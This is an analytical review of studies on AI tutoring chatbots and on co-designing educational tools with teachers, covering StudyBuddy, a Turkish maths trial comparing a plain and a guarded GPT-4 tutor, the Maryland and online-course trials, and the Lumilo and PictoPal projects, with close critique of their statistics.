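The finished StudyBuddy searched the course materials before replying and could draw multiple-choice questions from a bank. Lecturers gave it to their students in the run-up to exams.

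### What the lecturers gained

Yunus and colleagues surveyed the same 20 lecturers again after the exams. The lecturers' average agreement that they had enough time and resources to give all students personalised feedback rose from 2.15 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. Every answer was 3 or lower before StudyBuddy and 3 or higher afterwards. Their confidence in judging whether an AI reply was good teaching rose from 2.40 to 3.80. In interviews, several said that students asked them fewer repeated questions because they took the basic ones to the chatbot, though others noticed little change.

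I believe the claim about repeated questions, since lecturers would probably notice. The survey scores are harder to interpret because there was no comparison group of lecturers, nobody counted questions or hours, and the people rating the tool had helped choose it. A chatbot doesn't add hours to a lecturer's week, so either routine questions had been taking up a lot of time or lecturers now counted the chatbot's replies as feedback. In the second case, students gained only if those replies were any good.

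The lecturers also thought that students were more confident and panicked less. One said that students did "a lot better" in passing the exams and in their overall grades.

### The exam results depend on the comparison

Yunus and colleagues took exam results from lecturers' reports on two modules. Both exams were out of 45, with 20 marks for knowledge and 25 for applying it. The paper does not give the size of the comparison groups, so the effect sizes below are calculated as if those groups were the same size as the AI groups.

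| Module | Group | Average mark | SD | AI group's lead over this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Development Practices | With StudyBuddy (103 students) | 30.98 | 7.27 | |
| | Cohort A, no AI | 23.11 | 8.77 | +0.98 SD |
| | Cohort B, no AI | 30.60 | 6.71 | +0.05 SD |
| AI Ethics and Bias | With StudyBuddy | 17.04 | 4.70 | |
| | Control group, no AI | 17.43 | 5.15 | −0.08 SD |

StudyBuddy appears to have had an exceptionally large effect for a teaching tool when compared with cohort A, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 84th, but almost no effect when compared with cohort B. Both figures are correct and come from the same exam, so supporters and critics of the tool could each quote the one that suits them.

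The two cohorts without AI differ by 7.49 marks, or 0.96 SD. Differences in intake, teaching or timing may have caused this gap, which is nearly four times the 0.26 SD gain in the 19-university trial. A comparison between whole cohorts therefore can't pick out an effect as small as that gain.

Students were not randomly assigned to use StudyBuddy, and the researchers had no earlier marks for any of the groups. As Yunus and colleagues acknowledge, the chatbot may have raised a weak group's results by about 17 percentage points, or it may have had no effect on a group that was already strong. Even marks from a previous module would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

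The chatbot may still have helped. If cohort B also had about 100 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.22 to +0.33 SD, even before allowing for initial differences between the groups. That range includes a gain as large as the one in the 19-university trial.

In the ethics module, both groups scored under 5 out of 25 on the application questions, the kind the lecturers had most wanted help with. Yunus and colleagues suggest that AI helped with higher-order thinking, because the AI group scored 0.35 marks higher on one question that required it. On the other question they placed at the same level, the AI group scored 0.32 marks lower.

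They also argue that the chatbot made exam scores more reliable. They rely on the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much a student's mark would vary if the student could sit equivalent papers repeatedly. Their formula is

SD × √(1 − α)

where α (Cronbach's alpha) measures how consistently the questions in an exam rank the students. They report an error of 0.72 marks for the AI group in the software module, against 3.80 for cohort A and 3.53 for cohort B. But the AI group's SD was 7.27 and its alpha was 0.78, so the formula gives 7.27 × √0.22, or about 3.4 marks. The figure of 0.72 is probably the standard error of the mean, a different statistic with the same abbreviation, since 7.27 divided by the square root of 103 students is 0.72. With the correct figure, the reported improvement of about 80 per cent shrinks to 4 per cent against cohort B and 11 per cent against cohort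 A.

### Metacognitive offloading

To explain why happier lecturers did not mean higher marks, Yunus and colleagues point to how students used the chatbot. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a calculator or a shopping list. Students offload metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, when they let a chatbot plan a task, notice their confusion or check an answer for them. This can be more harmful than offloading arithmetic, because a student who no longer notices what she doesn't understand won't know what to revise.

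Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) coined the term "metacognitive laziness" for this kind of dependence in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*. They had 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, spend two hours reading and writing an essay on the future of education, then an hour revising it. They randomly assigned the students to revise with ChatGPT, a human writing expert on chat, checklist software or no extra help.

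The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two marks more than those of any other group, including the one with the expert. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of the subject matter or on another on a related subject, both taken within a day. Some students pasted ChatGPT's sentences into their essays, although the researchers had set it up to give advice and not to write the essay.

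The evidence for laziness comes from students' clicks and keystrokes. ChatGPT users went back and forth between the chat and their essay, while students without help were more likely to switch between revising and the readings or instructions. Students with the expert moved more between the instructions and evaluating their own work.

The evidence for metacognitive laziness is weaker than the name suggests. The ChatGPT group learned no less than the others, and students did much of the reading before the chatbot was available, so it had little chance to affect what they knew. With 25 to 35 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more. Students with ChatGPT planned and monitored their work about as often as students without help, so the argument rests on the order of their actions. Fan and colleagues list the lack of a proper measure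 of metacognitive laziness among the study's limitations. Dizon and colleagues have since developed one, the Metacognitive Laziness Scale, which an AlphaGalileo press notice, *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, presents as a tool for schools and researchers.

Later studies link offloading more directly to worse results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 558 people practised with an AI assistant or under related conditions and then took a test without it. For every 10 percentage points more often that a person had the assistant supply the answer, their odds of getting a test question right were 32 per cent lower. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, among students learning to write mathematical proofs, those who sent more messages to a chatbot did worse on a later exam, even after adjusting for their earlier performance and their confidence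 in their own ability. StudyBuddy's evaluation made no such adjustment. Both findings are correlations, and struggling students may ask for more help for reasons that the adjustments miss.

Offloading can also help. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) notes that it can free working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a study in which people put less effort into practising cover letters but later wrote better ones unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors. Whether offloading helps depends on which part of the work the learner hands over.

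### What the chat logs can support

StudyBuddy's logs contain 269 conversations with 1,674 messages from students. Yunus and colleagues found many signs of dependency in them, but most of these signs could also have a harmless explanation.

| Pattern | Share of student messages | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "give me" or "answer" | 40.1% | "Give me five practice questions", as the lecturers intended |
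| Fewer than five characters on average | 14.8% | "B" or "yes" in reply to the chatbot's own question |
| Apparently copied from an assignment or exam paper | 7.5% | Working through a past paper |
| No clear link to the student's modules | 81.9% | "Explain that again" |
| Asking the chatbot to verify something | 1.5% | Checking in the lecture notes instead |

The researchers had told StudyBuddy to ask follow-up questions and set mini-quizzes, so students' one-letter replies could mean it was working as intended. I doubt the innocent explanations account for everything, particularly the very low rate of checking. To find out, someone would need to read a sample of conversations and classify them by what the student was trying to do.

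The two most striking figures are also hard to reconcile. If four in five messages really had nothing to do with the course, students can hardly have used those messages to get StudyBuddy to do their coursework, so such use would not explain any failure to learn the material.

The total is also small. The software module alone had 103 students with access, so students averaged at most 2.6 conversations and about 16 messages each over the whole period. One lecturer said that weaker learners "used it nightly". A few may have, but then most of the others barely opened it. Light use would explain flat exam results more simply than dependency does. Students could have used ChatGPT instead, which these logs would not show.

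Yunus and colleagues conclude that weaker students became the most dependent on the chatbot and that it may have widened the gap between them and stronger students. The claim about dependence comes from lecturers' impressions, because the logs were anonymised and the paper does not match messages to marks. The researchers cite a small rise in how sharply the ethics exam's questions separated high scorers from low scorers as evidence of a widening gap. But the spread of marks on the same exam was smaller in the AI group than in the control group, which is evidence against a widening gap.

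Lecturers' reports of growing confidence among weaker students are no more reassuring. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of help for computer science students. Generative AI raised their confidence more than one of the alternatives did, but led to the worst quiz results.

### The limits the lecturers set

Before the lecturers chose a chatbot, several had already named over-reliance and copying as risks. In the workshops, they agreed that the tool should offer step-by-step guidance "rather than direct answers", explain concepts and never supply full exam answers.

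Little of this made it into StudyBuddy's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The prompt instructed it to avoid "giving direct answers without any explanation", so it could still answer a student who typed "give me the answer" if it included an explanation. It had no instruction to withhold exam answers or to let the student try first. The practice-question tool hid each answer behind a "Show Answer" button, which a student could click without attempting the question.

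The list of requirements had the same weakness. It set targets for accuracy (above 95 per cent) and response time (under three seconds), but none for what students should be able to do without the chatbot. The group listed a dashboard for lecturers to monitor students' use among the essential features when it chose the chatbot, but made it a "should-have" when it ranked the requirements. After the exams, lecturers mentioned dependency more often than any other concern.

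So the lecturers' involvement changed the designers' concerns more than it changed the design. Teachers can say a tool should not do students' thinking for them, but someone still has to turn that into a rule for the software and check whether the software follows it.

### Whose problem the workshops defined

The lecturers considered several versions of the central problem, including that students lacked timely, personal support before exams. They settled on "Current support mechanisms cannot scale to meet individual student needs", which describes a shortage of lecturers' time. When they voted on priorities, instant explanations and automated replies to repeated questions tied for the most votes, with five each. The lecturers also discussed how to get students to attempt a problem first, but those questions were not among the top five.

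A chatbot is a good solution to the problem as they defined it. It is a less obvious solution to the problems the same lecturers had described in their interviews, where they said students remembered the steps without the reasons and couldn't organise a written argument. Those problems might have led to a tool that made students write short answers and then criticised the answers. Several lecturers had also warned that easy answers could reduce effort, and help at any hour is particularly well suited to last-minute cramming.

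No students took part in the workshops. The lecturers mapped everyone affected and rated weaker students and those with special educational needs as having very high interest but low influence. They rated their own influence as high. They invented three typical students, based on real ones they knew, and acted out conversations with a paper prototype. "Chloe", the struggling student, asks what a concept means, requests a simpler explanation and is offered a practice question. Only 9 per cent of the real students' messages showed signs of being follow-up questions.

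Yunus and colleagues openly set out to build a tool "with lecturers, for lecturers", and by the lecturers' own account they succeeded. That success doesn't show that students benefited.

Inviting students might not have changed the choice. The lecturers imagined Chloe as anxious, behind with her revision and afraid to ask questions in class, and a real student in her position would probably have voted for instant answers too.

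## A maths chatbot with and without teachers' guidance

StudyBuddy's instructions never required students to attempt a question before they saw the answer. A trial at a large high school in Türkiye tested the effect of such a rule. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave some maths classes a plain chatbot and others the same chatbot with teachers' notes and rules about giving hints. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the trial in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Both chatbots used the same AI model, interface and exercises, so the trial comes close to a direct test of what teaching knowledge adds to a model.

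### Practice with help, then an exam without it

The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, across about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths. The teacher began each session by reviewing a topic at the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam with their laptops shut. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

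The groups differed only in how they practised. The control classes used their textbooks and notes, as usual. A second group could also use "GPT Base", the plain chatbot, and a third could use "GPT Tutor", the guarded one. Both ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups, within the limits of the timetable and 52 laptops. The school also assigns students to its ordinary classes at random. The main analysis leaves out the honours classes, which the school fills differently. Graders from outside the school marked the students' papers blind.

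| Group | Practice, out of 100 | Unaided exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The figures for the two chatbots are the control group's average plus the estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent and the guarded tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent below the control group, a gap of about 0.2 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Students who had practised with the guarded tutor scored almost the same as the control group.

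The size of the plain chatbot's harm is less certain than its direction. The researchers' preregistered analysis, a set of t-tests without the adjustments, estimates the harm at 3.5 marks instead of 5.4. The guarded tutor's result is more certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so the trial could have missed a small gain but not one as large as the 0.26 SD in the 19-university trial.

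### How the guarded tutor worked

The researchers instructed the plain chatbot to tutor the student through the current problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who typed "what is the answer?" therefore usually got a full solution.

The guarded tutor had a much longer prompt, which set out how a conversation should go:

1. Ask the student to show their work and say where they are stuck, and give no help until they have.
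2. Point out any mistake and explain why it is wrong, then give as small a hint as possible.
3. Give more help if the student still struggles, up to the next step of the solution.
4. Never give the full solution, even if the student asks the chatbot to play a role or ignore its rules.
5. When the student proposes an answer, confirm whether it is right. If they reached it without help, ask them to explain how.

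The prompt also contained notes on each problem. In one problem, the student had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to it: find the slope of the original line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation using the point, and simplify. They also included responses to likely difficulties. If the student had not started, the chatbot should ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, it should warn them that the equation was not in the form that shows the slope directly.

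Teachers supplied the notes and wrote the exercises and exams, while the researchers wrote the rules. The teachers were mainly Özge Kabakcı, a co-author of the paper and former head of the school's maths department, who led the work on the materials, and another former teacher at the school, whom the researchers hired part-time. Bastani and colleagues do not describe students or the rest of the maths staff helping to decide how the chatbot should behave. The study is a good test of putting teachers' knowledge into a tool, but its design process was much narrower than the workshops in Singapore.

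### Which part of the guidance mattered

The guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot in both its notes and its rules, so the exam results alone can't show which prevented the harm. The researchers' analysis of mistakes gives some indication.

The researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51 per cent of the time. It used the wrong method in 42 per cent of cases and made an arithmetic error in 8 per cent. The researchers then estimated how students' marks varied with the chatbot's error rate on each problem.

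The plain chatbot raised practice marks by an estimated 36 points on problems it always got right, about the same as the guarded tutor's 34. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of wrong methods lowered this gain by about 4.5 points, and the same increase in arithmetic slips lowered it by about 4.9. At the average error rates, the gain falls by about 23 points, to the 13 or 14 seen in the trial. The guarded tutor therefore did better in practice almost entirely because the teachers' solutions prevented the mistakes that the plain chatbot made.

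On the exam, however, students who had used the plain chatbot scored about 3.5 points below the control group even on problems whose practice versions the chatbot always got right. Their overall gap was 5.4 points. The 3.5-point estimate is imprecise and compatible with no loss at all, but it fits the researchers' view that the main problem was copying, since a copied solution teaches little even when it is correct. If so, most of the protection came from the rule against giving answers, which the researchers wrote.

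A fourth group using a chatbot with the rules but without the teachers' notes would have tested this. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a related comparison with 274 people, in which learning gains from ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints did not differ significantly. Today's models solve school maths far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, so they need a teacher's worked solutions less. Teachers can still contribute by identifying the mistakes their own students make and judging when help should stop.

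The messages show how the rules changed students' behaviour. In the plain chatbot's first session, 38 per cent of students' opening messages repeated the question and 29 per cent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 36 per cent asked for the answer. With the guarded tutor, the most common opening message in the fourth session was an attempted answer. Students also sent it more messages and spent 13 per cent more time with it.

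That makes the lack of any exam gain more surprising. Students who try, get stuck and receive a hint are doing roughly what a good tutor would want. Perhaps the hints still gave too much help, since a student who receives the next step each time can finish a problem without choosing a method. The control students also practised without help, as they would have to work in the exam. The exam came minutes after the practice and used near-copies of its problems, which should have favoured any tool that taught something. But only a later test could show a difference in what students retained.

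### What students believed they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students with the plain chatbot did worse than the control group but did not report doing worse or learning less. Students with the guarded tutor believed they had done better, though they had not. They also rated the practice as more useful than the control group did.

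Students also reported in the survey how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with the control group, those who had used the plain chatbot would give up 2.2 more minutes, and those who had used the guarded tutor 3.7 more. These answers are a reasonable measure of how much students valued the help during an exam, but weak evidence of whether they had learned anything by practising with it.

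The estimate for perceived learning with the plain chatbot is slightly negative, and its confidence interval does not rule out that students noticed some of the loss. Students also correctly rated the guarded tutor above the plain chatbot, but they misjudged the more basic comparison between having a chatbot and having none.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found the opposite error in the physics experiment mentioned earlier, where students underestimated what they had learned in active classes. The researchers attributed this partly to active learning being harder work, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly. The Turkish students' misjudgement fits the same explanation, since practice with a chatbot went smoothly and smooth practice feels like progress.

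Students don't always misjudge their learning in the same way. In the survey behind *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 per cent in classes with little. But in the trial behind *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may judge their own learning better. The Hechinger Report described a Harvard physics course in which students with a research-based AI tutor learned more than twice as much as in class and felt more engaged. Because engagement and learning rose together there, a testbed can't correct students' ratings by assuming that higher ratings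 always mean less learning.

A co-design group that relies on what learners say can therefore make a tool clearer and more pleasant, and may even choose the better of two chatbots, but it cannot find out whether either one teaches. In Türkiye, a student panel would probably have recommended the guarded tutor enthusiastically, and it would not have warned against the plain one. Asking more students would not help, because the problem is what students can perceive about their own learning.

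An unaided exam after each round of design would help if enough students took it. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.2 SD takes about 390 students in each group, and more if they share classes. A design group of 20 could still compare its own exam papers with its own ratings, which might make its members more careful about what they recommend.

### What later trials found

It is still unclear whether AI tutors help, even with newer models. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, though both models are now old. How students use a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

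Two large school trials of tutors that coach students found small gains. One, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), involved more than 6,000 middle-school students. Alp Sungu, who co-led the Turkish trial, is a co-author. Requiring some students to get three answers in a row right before moving on did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. Adding an AI tutor that took them through each mistake step by step produced only marginally significant gains on that test, mostly on material they had practised. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the researchers think the tutor helped because it made students slow down. Without it, they could skim a worked example and move on.

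*One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach them without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The students received the exercises and the tutor together, so the AI's share of that gain is unclear.

The trials by Contractor and Reyes and by Fischer and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that university students may not need such guardrails. With an exam or a task ahead of them, they may ask better questions than fifteen-year-olds in a compulsory class, so a rule that protects one group may hinder another. This is a good reason to involve people who know the learners, provided that someone then tests their choice.

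### A tutor that instructors could adjust but rarely did

The University of Maryland gave instructors such a choice. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study an AI study assistant the university had developed before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all.

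The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the Turkish trial. Instructors could choose its course materials and set it either to answer directly or to guide students towards an answer. These two modes differed in nearly the same way as the two Turkish chatbots. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that direct answers were the default and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of term. Being able to adjust the tool made little difference here because most instructors left the most important setting unchanged.

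Students in the classes with the assistant got lower final grades. The gap was 0.37 SD when Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second estimate falls short of the usual threshold for significance. In sections of the same course, students with the assistant also opened fewer pages on the course website (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Some of this may simply be because students asked the assistant instead. But recorded participation, which includes submitting assignments, taking quizzes and joining discussions, was also 0.90 SD lower. Estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

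Bartanen doubts these results, mainly because only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those used it for a single session. If the assistant harmed only its users, an average loss of 0.29 SD across all students with access would mean an average loss of about 1.9 SD per user (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student to about the 3rd percentile, which is hard to believe when many users tried the assistant only once.

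Either the assistant's presence affected students who never used it, or the two groups of classes differed for other reasons. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university and beyond. For instance, an official AI tool might have encouraged students to use other chatbots. But with only 15 instructors on each side, one group could also have ended up with stricter markers or duller course websites by chance, and final grades depend more on the instructor's marking than scores on a common exam would. The trial is good evidence that the assistant, as instructors set it up, did not produce a large benefit, but weak evidence that the assistant itself did so much damage.

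Few students used the assistant, and about 74 per cent of their requests were for facts, explanations or solutions. Another 11 per cent concerned practice or test preparation, and 0.7 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work. These figures don't show how much metacognitive offloading took place, but students were hardly using the assistant as a tutor.

Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* notes that many students do not engage with AI tutors, and that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. Use was higher in another study by Liu, of a maths tutor called Goblins in Arizona middle schools, where teachers decided which problems to assign and to whom. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week. Barshay reports that those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-style year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less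 or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated.

### When the offer itself lowers engagement

An earlier trial gives some evidence that offering a chatbot can affect people who don't use it. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, studied 5,831 students on a free online programming course in 2023. They gave 3,581 randomly chosen students access to GPT-4 through the course website and told them about it by email. The email led to an explanation of the chatbot's benefits and risks, and they designed the chatbot's prompts to keep it from giving out homework solutions. Nine days later, all the students could take an optional four-hour exam.

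Only 14.2 per cent of the students with access used the chatbot before the exam, a share very close to Maryland's. Students with access were less likely to take the exam than those without (44.1 against 48.4 per cent), and they completed less homework. Among those who used the chatbot, 62.4 per cent took the exam, a higher share than in the control group, so the decline probably came mostly from students who heard about the chatbot but did not use it. Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer may have reminded people learning to code that AI could take the jobs they hoped for, or put off those who distrust AI. They did not test either explanation directly.

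The size of the effect matters for the Maryland dispute. The drop of 4.3 percentage points in exam attendance is about 0.09 SD, a tenth of the fall in participation that Liu and colleagues found. So an offer can put students off, but this trial gives no reason to expect an effect nearly as large as theirs.

Among students who took the exam, those with access to the chatbot averaged 87.0 and the others 86.1. Nie and colleagues estimated the gain for students who used the chatbot by assuming that access affected scores only through use. About a fifth of the exam-takers with access had used it, so the 0.91-point difference implies an average gain of about 4.5 points per user (0.91 ÷ 0.20). The researchers prefer an estimate of 6.9 points, which also includes predicted scores for students who skipped the exam.

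Both figures are uncertain. The larger one has a 90 per cent interval of 0.3 to 14.1 points, and is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for the number of tests they ran. More than half of the students never took the exam, and the offer changed who did. The researchers also could not check whether students used the public version of ChatGPT during the exam, so it may not have measured what they could do unaided.

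Access to the chatbot may have had the opposite effect on one group in the same trial. In countries with low scores on the United Nations' index of health, schooling and income, 42.3 per cent of students with access took the exam, against 27.5 per cent of those without. This group had only 180 students, and the difference was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the difference is real, a chatbot's average effect on engagement combines opposite effects on different learners, and a panel drawn from one country would find only the effect in that country.

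## Earlier tools for which the effect of involving users was measured

To measure the effect of involving users, researchers need to compare a tool with a similar one made without users, or at least compare tools whose makers involved users to different degrees. Very few studies do either. The closest ones predate chatbots and concern smart glasses for maths teachers, computer activities for kindergartens, and health games.

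### What teachers changed in Lumilo

Before chatbots, the AI tutors in schools were mostly intelligent tutoring systems, which take pupils through problems step by step and adapt to each pupil. When everyone is on a different problem, a teacher can't easily tell who needs help. Between about 2017 and 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Lumilo, a pair of glasses that shows the teacher a symbol above each pupil's head. A red question mark, for example, means that the pupil looks unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software.

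Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) began the design process described in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* by asking five maths teachers what superpowers they would like to have in class. All five wanted to see pupils' thought processes and to know who was truly stuck and who was nearly there. Knowing whether pupils had really mastered something ranked lower than most other common ideas, although estimates of mastery are central to the reports that tutoring systems usually give teachers. A developer who started from the available data would probably have built a display of those estimates.

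Four of the five teachers had wanted to know which pupils were making careless errors, but when the researchers showed a mock-up with such labels over pupils' heads, every teacher in that round disliked the idea of a computer judging motivation. Teachers also rejected a system that would tell them to move on to another pupil, which they saw as a threat to their autonomy. Later, after trying a realistic prototype, they asked for recommendations about whom to help and how.

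For that prototype, the researchers replayed recordings of real lessons on the screens of an empty computer lab. A teacher wearing the glasses walked among the seats for 40 minutes and said aloud what they would do. Teachers noticed when an alert came too often or too seldom, and the researchers adjusted it. The alert for struggling pupils at first relied on recent errors. After several rounds, it also covered pupils who avoided the software's hints or who used them and stayed stuck, and its symbol glowed brighter the longer a pupil was stuck. Teachers also wanted to see examples of a pupil's mistakes beside the software's diagnosis, so that they could disagree with it.

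These teachers changed how the tool worked, whereas in Singapore, StudyBuddy's instructions barely reflected the lecturers' limits on direct answers. The researchers had built Lumilo so that they could change an alert during a session, which let a teacher see the result of a suggestion while still wearing the glasses.

The researchers measured how teachers divided their time, rather than assuming that satisfied teachers would teach pupils better. In an earlier study without Lumilo, all four teachers said they tried to give most of their time to pupils they expected to struggle, but the researchers found no significant link between pupils' test scores and how much time each received. In six replayed lessons with Lumilo, teachers spent significantly more time beside the seats of low scorers, even though the glasses did not use the scores.

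Four classroom pilots followed, with 14 teachers and 304 pupils. Holstein and Aleven (2021) explain in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* that the team wrote down how the glasses were supposed to change teachers' behaviour, how that would change pupils' behaviour, and how that would improve learning. The team then used records of where teachers spent their time to revise both the design and this theory.

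### The classroom experiment

The experiment involved 343 middle-school pupils in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers in four schools. All the teachers had used AI tutors before and had taught maths at this level for at least five years. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions:

- The teacher walked round the room as usual, without glasses.
- The teacher wore a reduced version of Lumilo, which could show any pupil's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis.
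- The teacher wore the full version.

Pupils took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with an AI tutor called Lynnette for two lessons, and took another 15-minute test outside the software. The researchers excluded 57 pupils who missed a day, leaving 286.

Pupils learned more when their teacher wore the full version than when the teacher wore the reduced version or no glasses. Part of the benefit came from the analysis and part from the glasses themselves. The researchers thought the glasses themselves might have motivated pupils, who knew their teacher could see their screens, the education magazine Tes reported in *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn*. Without the reduced version, the researchers would have attributed that effect to the analysis.

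The gains went mainly to pupils who started with low scores, while pupils with high scores did about equally well in every condition. Teachers with the full version also spent much more time with the low scorers. The visits were short, averaging about 24 seconds in the pilots, and the teacher often asked a question, such as what the pupil should do next.

Holstein and Aleven show the gains in a chart without giving effect sizes, so the gains are hard to compare with those in other trials. Their statistical model accounted for pupils sharing classes, but 18 classes across three conditions is still a small experiment, and it tested learning over only two lessons.

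The experiment also tested the glasses, not the co-design. Both versions came out of the same work with teachers, and no class used glasses that engineers had designed alone. The case for co-design rests on the design history, which shows that teachers supplied ideas the researchers might have missed. In the pilots, for instance, the glasses flagged a pupil for abusing hints. The teacher thought this was out of character, went over, and learned that the pupil was colour-blind and could not see the software's red and green feedback. The alert was wrong about the cause, but it was useful to a teacher who knew the pupil and was free to doubt it, as teachers had asked to be.

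Pupils had a smaller part, commenting at their teachers' invitation after each pilot lesson, when the main design was complete. One pupil worried at first that the teacher would "spy on us", then said it was "awesome" that the teacher knew when to help. One pupil typed secret messages into the box for equations, and several classes wanted a more private way to talk to the teacher, which Lumilo did not provide.

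The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the US government's education research agency, is paying almost $2 million for a successor, Lumilo 2. According to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), teachers and students will take part in the co-design, followed by two randomised experiments. One will compare live information with day-old information. The other will test whether recommendations about whom to help, the feature teachers first refused and then requested, have any added effect. Neither experiment will include a version made without teachers.

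### Three roles for kindergarten teachers

Researchers in the Netherlands varied how much teachers were involved in PictoPal, a set of early literacy activities for children aged four to six, done partly on a computer and partly away from it. Children might write a shopping list on screen using pictures and spoken words, print it, and then use it to "buy" the ingredients in a corner of the classroom. The activities are meant to show children what writing is for, so much depends on whether the teacher connects the computer work with the classroom play.

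*Teacher roles in designing technology-rich learning activities for early literacy* (2014) compares ten teachers and their classes. Some teachers carried out ready-made activities, some adapted existing ones together, and some designed new ones together. The researchers interviewed the teachers, observed how far they integrated the activities into their teaching, and tested the children before and after.

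| Teachers' role | Integration into teaching | Teachers' views | Children's early literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out ready-made activities | Lowest | Worried about practicality | Significant gain |
| Adapted existing activities | In between | Worried about practicality and had reservations about the role | Significant gain |
| Designed new activities | Highest | Positive, and felt they co-owned the activities | Significant gain |

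Teachers' involvement was clearly associated with better use of the activities. But Cviko, McKenney and Voogt (2015), in *Exploring teacher roles and pupil outcomes in technology-rich early literacy learning*, report that children's results were "not straightforwardly related" to how well teachers had integrated the activities.

The separate studies of each role had similar results. *The Teacher as Re-Designer of Technology Integrated Activities* (2013) tested 102 children in one year and 119 in the next, and found that classes whose teachers had adapted PictoPal did better than comparison classes. Teachers integrated the activities more over time, but this did not explain the differences in gains. In an earlier study with 95 children, Cviko, McKenney and Voogt also found significant gains with PictoPal but no link between high gains and high integration.

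These results don't show that the three roles were equally good for children. A significant gain in each group means that each probably improved, but the gains could still differ in size. The groups were also very small. *Teachers as co-designers of technology-rich learning activities for early literacy*, which studied the co-design role, involved seven teachers and observed three classes. If each class had 25 children, a comparison with another group of three classes could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.46 SD or more, even ignoring the similarity between children in the same class. Such a comparison could easily miss a benefit or loss from co-design of half that size.

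The researchers also did not randomly assign teachers to the roles, so one group may have had keener teachers or better-prepared children.

Cviko and colleagues conclude only that schools could "responsibly" involve their teachers in designing such activities. The evidence supports that, since children gained when teachers designed the activities. It doesn't show that the design meetings were worth the teachers' time, because children whose teachers used the ready-made version gained too. The best argument for the meetings is that co-designers were willing to keep using PictoPal after the research ended. A programme that teachers use for five years can do more good than an equally effective one they drop after a term, but someone would have to follow the schools to find out whether teachers kept using PictoPal.

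### Health games made with and without players

*Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) examined this question across 58 games that promote healthy living, such as eating better, exercising or managing an illness. Each game had been tested in at least one randomised trial. The games are very different from AI tutors, but their makers had the same reason for consulting users. They expected a game to work better if it fit players' preferences better.

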